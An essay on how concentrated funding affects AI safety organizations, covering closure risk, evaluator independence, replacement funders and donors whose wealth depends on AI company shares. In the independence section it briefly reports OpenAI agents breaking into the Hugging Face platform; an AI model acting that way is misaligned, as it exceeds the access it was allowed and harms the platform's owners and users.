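The Center for AI Safety probably got 98% of its 2022 revenue from FTX, which collapsed that November. The next year the Center took in more than twice as much money. So a high share from one funder doesn't mean that an organization will close if that funder disappears. The share alone also can't establish two other conclusions people draw from it, that the organization isn't independent or that nobody else wants to pay for its work. Any of the three may still be true in a given case.

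### Risk of closure

How long an organization can last without its main funder depends on its savings and on what the funder has already promised. Suppose the organization spends C a month and the main funder covers a fraction m of that. When the funder's payments stop, there is a gap of m × C every month. With savings of L and n months of promised payments still to come, the organization can carry on without cuts for about

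n + L ÷ (m × C) months

as long as its other income continues. The three organizations in this invented example each spend $500,000 a month.

| Largest funder's share | Savings | Payments still promised | Time before the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $6 million | 18 months | 33 months |
| 80% | $500,000 | 3 months | About 4 months |
| 30% | $150,000 | None | 1 month |

The organization with the lowest share from one funder is in the most danger. An organization also needs savings it can spend on anything, because it can't pay rent with a grant restricted to one research project. Promised funding is worth less if the funder can cancel it at short notice.

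Epoch AI resembles the first row. Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of Epoch AI's listed donations, but has announced a three-year renewal. Redwood Research had almost no income in 2024, yet ended the year with enough cash to keep spending at the same rate for two more years.

Apart Research was closer to the third row. In 2025 it tried to raise $954,800 in 21 days, enough to fund eight staff for about a year, and warned that it might have to disband the team. It had dozens of sponsors and several general grants of $90,000 to $400,000. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, Apart said that the Long-Term Future Fund had rated its application highly but was too short of money to fund it, and also blamed slow decisions by funders. Apart was asking for donations, so it had a reason to stress causes outside its control. The episode still shows that having several funders is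 little help if few of them pay for salaries.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, closed for lack of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it more than once. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former staff member's account, blames funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy, but also lists the Center's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Several people who knew the funders told the writer that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. When funders leave because an organization is struggling, their departure is partly a symptom of its problems, and getting a smaller share of its money from its largest funder might not have saved it.

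When a funder collapses, an organization can lose past grants as well as future ones, because creditors may try to recover money already paid. The payments to the Center for AI Safety that FTX's lawyers sought to investigate were larger than the Center's total remaining assets at the end of 2022, so it couldn't have returned the money then. By the time the lawyers acted, Open Philanthropy had given the Center millions more. The Center's 2023 largest-funder share measures its dependence on Open Philanthropy, so it doesn't reflect this risk.

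Other organizations have survived losing a main funder. Lightcone turned to private donors after Coefficient stopped recommending grants to it, and Wild Animal Initiative found another foundation to replace Good Ventures through 2026. But groups that closed are harder to find, so these cases don't show how common survival is.

### Research on concentrated revenue

The best large study of closures, *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019), found that US charities with more varied income were less likely to dissolve. It covered 272,729 charities between 2005 and 2015. A charity counted as dissolved if it filed nothing for three years and permanently lost its tax-exempt status, as 9,663 (3.5%) did.

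The researchers scored each charity's income from 0, if it all came from one source, to 1, if it came equally from four. After they adjusted for size, age, debt and other factors, charities scoring 1 had a 40% lower risk of dissolving in any given year than charities scoring 0. A charity that gets half its income from gifts and half from fees scores 0.67, which implies a risk about 29% lower than that of a charity funded only by gifts. Since only about 0.7% of the charities dissolved in a typical year, that is a difference of roughly 0.2 percentage points a year.

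The four sources were contributions, fees, investments and everything else, so the score doesn't measure how many donors a charity has. METR, which gets almost all its income from contributions, would score close to 0 whether it had one donor or a hundred. Lightcone would score about 0.67 because it rents out a venue. The study is therefore better evidence for earning some income than for finding a second foundation. Lu and colleagues also warn that the relationship may not be causal and that some of the dissolved charities had merged or finished their work.

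Research on broader measures of financial health is less favorable to diversification. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?*, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager, who published a meta-analysis of this research in 2019, call the findings messy and conflicting. Diversification helped in some studies, made no difference in others and did harm in the rest. Hung and Hager consider the arguments for and against it about even. The findings conflict partly because researchers measure different things, such as growth, stability or survival. Chikoto and colleagues, for example, found that more diversified nonprofits grew more slowly when income was divided into many categories.

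*Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed the finances of 11,335 emergency nonprofits between 2003 and 2020. Those nonprofits may differ a lot from AI safety institutes. Taken together, the studies plausibly suggest that varied income makes a nonprofit steadier but slower to grow. None of them measures the largest funder's share, so they give no reason to think the danger jumps at 50%.

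### Loss of independence

A dominant funder can influence an organization without asking for anything. *Two Coefficient Givings Beat One Twice as Big* (Lewars, 2026) describes strategy meetings the author remembers, where staff asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars argues that one program officer's judgment can practically decide whether a grantee survives. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, since he advises rich donors and runs his own fund.

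A funder's influence depends on the kind of grant as well as its size. A three-year general grant lets an organization choose its own projects and publish unwelcome results long before it needs a renewal. A funder that pays for one project at a time chooses the work directly. A foundation that supplies 70% of a budget through long general grants may therefore have less control than one that supplies 30% through yearly project grants.

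Critics worry most about organizations that evaluate AI companies. They argue that an evaluator has lost its independence if it couldn't afford to publish damaging findings, even if it has found none so far. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, and argues that AI safety lacks the safeguards that medicine developed, such as compulsory disclosure.

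The essay's main example is SaferAI, which rates twelve companies' safety practices against 65 criteria and consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI's primary funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is an observer on the company's board. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its rating method.

The essay also points to personal ties at the largest funder. The funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that these ties had affected any grant, but criticizes the lack of any mechanism to prevent that.

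The evaluators' conduct is some evidence against the critics. SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, was one of two organizations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Stan. But OpenAI chose its own investigators, and the case doesn't test whether Coefficient's grantees would be equally willing to criticize Anthropic. SaferAI's ratings are also inconclusive, because Anthropic could rank first through merit or bias. Comparing ratings of the same companies by evaluators with unrelated funders would be a better test.

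Organizations and funders have also adopted rules to limit conflicts of interest. METR refuses gifts from frontier AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures give away their stakes in AI companies by default. These rules deal with financial interests better than with friendships and marriages. Coefficient Giving also concedes that independent funders have corrected its mistakes. For example, it was slow to recognize that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some.

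The largest funder's share is a poor guide to conflicts of this kind. Tallinn's interest in Anthropic would be the same if he supplied 20% of SaferAI's budget instead of most of it, though displeasing him would then put less of that budget at risk. The share also doesn't measure METR's reliance on AI companies for access to their models.

### Would another donor step in?

Lewars proposes calling funding too concentrated when no other funder could supply most of the grantee's budget if the main funder left. He believes this is true of many of Coefficient's grantees.

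Two groups that each get 90% of their money from one funder can have very different chances of replacing it, depending on their size. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $15 million in 2025, so it could take over funding a group that costs $1 million a year. It couldn't replace Coefficient as Epoch's funder, because Coefficient's October 2026 payment to Epoch alone was $22.7 million.

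More large funders are arriving. In summer 2026 Manifund expected the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety that year, up from nothing in 2025, and Macroscopic to increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million. But Manifund counted only two people working on AI safety grants at the Foundation. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people do this work worldwide. If they handled all of the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund later forecast for 2026, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million on average. A new funder with plenty of money might still take too long to investigate a group that has three months of savings.

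Some groups have fewer possible replacement funders because of their legal form. US donors can't deduct gifts to organizations set up mainly for advocacy, and *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* notes that foundations and donor-advised funds often can't support such groups.

A funder's share can also be high because other donors have chosen not to give to the same organization. Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. A donor who believes this has good reason to support groups that Good Ventures won't fund instead of its established grantees. The same donor might be willing to fund one of those grantees if Good Ventures withdrew. To learn whether anyone would replace a funder's money, a researcher has to ask other funders or wait for a funder to leave.

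### Shares that organizations control

A share just under half may result from a recipient's own limit. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees, for example, don't want most of their money to come from one source. A group that limits its largest funder to a fraction c of its income can accept c ÷ (1 − c) more dollars from that funder for each additional outside dollar, or about $1 if the limit is half. Coefficient has occasionally made this explicit by offering to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar.

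Suppose a group raises $2 million from other donors and its main funder offers $6 million. If it accepts the full offer, its budget is $8 million and that funder's share is 75%. If it limits the main funder to half of its budget, it can accept only $2 million of the offer, which leaves it with a budget of $4 million and a largest-funder share of 50%. The group then looks less dependent because it turned down $4 million that the main funder was still willing to give.

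The same limit makes smaller donors more important than their shares suggest. If an outside donor who gives this group $1 million leaves, the group must also turn away $1 million from its main funder, unless it relaxes its rule. Losing a donor who supplied 25% of the budget would then cut the group's income in half, from $4 million to $2 million.

Researchers could look for limits like these by checking whether many organizations report shares of 45% to 50% and few report 50% to 55%. It would be simpler to ask each organization whether it has a limit and how much money it has refused because of it. Without this information, a count at the 50% threshold will put an organization that could have grown but refused the money in a different category from one that nobody else would fund, even though the same foundation would be willing to pay for most of either one's budget.

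### Is it worth diversifying?

Groups whose influence depends on who funds them, such as policy institutes and evaluators, have the strongest case for diversifying. They gain credibility as well as protection. A second funder can also keep a good project going when the first misjudges it.

The most obvious drawback of adding funding sources is the staff time it takes. Each funder has its own application, deadlines and reports, and a new kind of income may require new skills. Hung and Hager add that donors may give less to an organization that seems to have plenty of other support. *Truth or Consequences*, written by consultants in Nonprofit Quarterly, found that a third line of business tended to make nonprofits less profitable because it added more costs than revenue.

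Apart's 2025 budget allowed $691,200 to pay eight people, so having one of them spend half their time on fundraising would cost about $43,000 a year, or less than 5% of the total budget. But in a team of eight the fundraiser is often the director, whose time is worth much more to the research than half an average salary, so this figure understates what the organization gives up to reduce its risk of closing.

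Having more funders also has drawbacks for the field. Lewars accepts that new grantmakers would probably make worse decisions at first, compete for the same few experienced staff and sometimes pay twice for the same work. He also discusses the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead because one funder out of many is too optimistic about it. If each funder independently had a 10% chance of wrongly backing such a project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 10% with one funder, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen. Lewars replies that a handful of funders who compare notes would avoid much of this, and that a lone dominant funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

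Whether to seek more funders depends on the organization. For a small research group with a sympathetic main funder, a longer grant and a year's reserves may reduce the risk of closure more cheaply than a search for five new donors. These measures would do much less for an evaluator that needs outsiders to trust its findings.

### Separate donors, one source of wealth

Diversifying works less well when donors' fortunes rise and fall together, which may be increasingly the case in AI safety. Tallinn and Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

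Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could add many more donors of this kind. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion in a private sale, but this money is for the business, not charity.

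Nobody knows how much of the donors' money will go to AI safety. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare also hope to get some of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. The stock's value also changes quickly. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45% above it by December 4. At that price, the founders' $112 billion would have been worth about $162 billion.

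The largest-funder share could fall while this shared risk grows. Suppose an institute gets $8 million from Coefficient and $2 million from unrelated donors, so Coefficient's share is 80%. Ten Anthropic employees then give it $1 million each. Coefficient's share drops to 40%, and the institute no longer counts as dependent at the 50% threshold. But half of its income now comes from people whose wealth depends on one company's shares. If the share price collapsed and all ten stopped giving, the institute would lose $10 million, compared with $8 million if Coefficient left.

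A standard formula from finance shows how little protection such donors may provide. Suppose n donors give equal amounts, each donor's giving varies with standard deviation σ (as a fraction of its usual size), and any two donors' giving has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the institute's total income, as a fraction of its usual size, is then

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

An institute with four equal donors has a largest-funder share of 25%, whether or not the donors' giving is correlated. If the correlation ρ is zero, the institute's total income varies half as much, in percentage terms, as each donor's giving. If ρ is 0.8, it varies 92% as much, and the four donors steady the institute's income about as well as 1.2 unrelated donors would.

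Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. Her evidence is a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. That figure covers every cause, and much of the field's current money comes from older fortunes, so her conclusion is more a warning about the next few years than a description of 2026. If valuations rise because AI systems are more powerful, the link could also help the field by increasing money for safety when it is needed most.

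To measure the risk, a researcher could group donors by the company their wealth came from and calculate the largest group's share of funding alongside the largest funder's. Donors who have already sold their stock would need to be counted separately, because a later fall in its price doesn't reduce cash in a donor-advised fund. Selling also removes a donor's financial interest in what an evaluator says about the company, though a former employee may still feel loyal to it.
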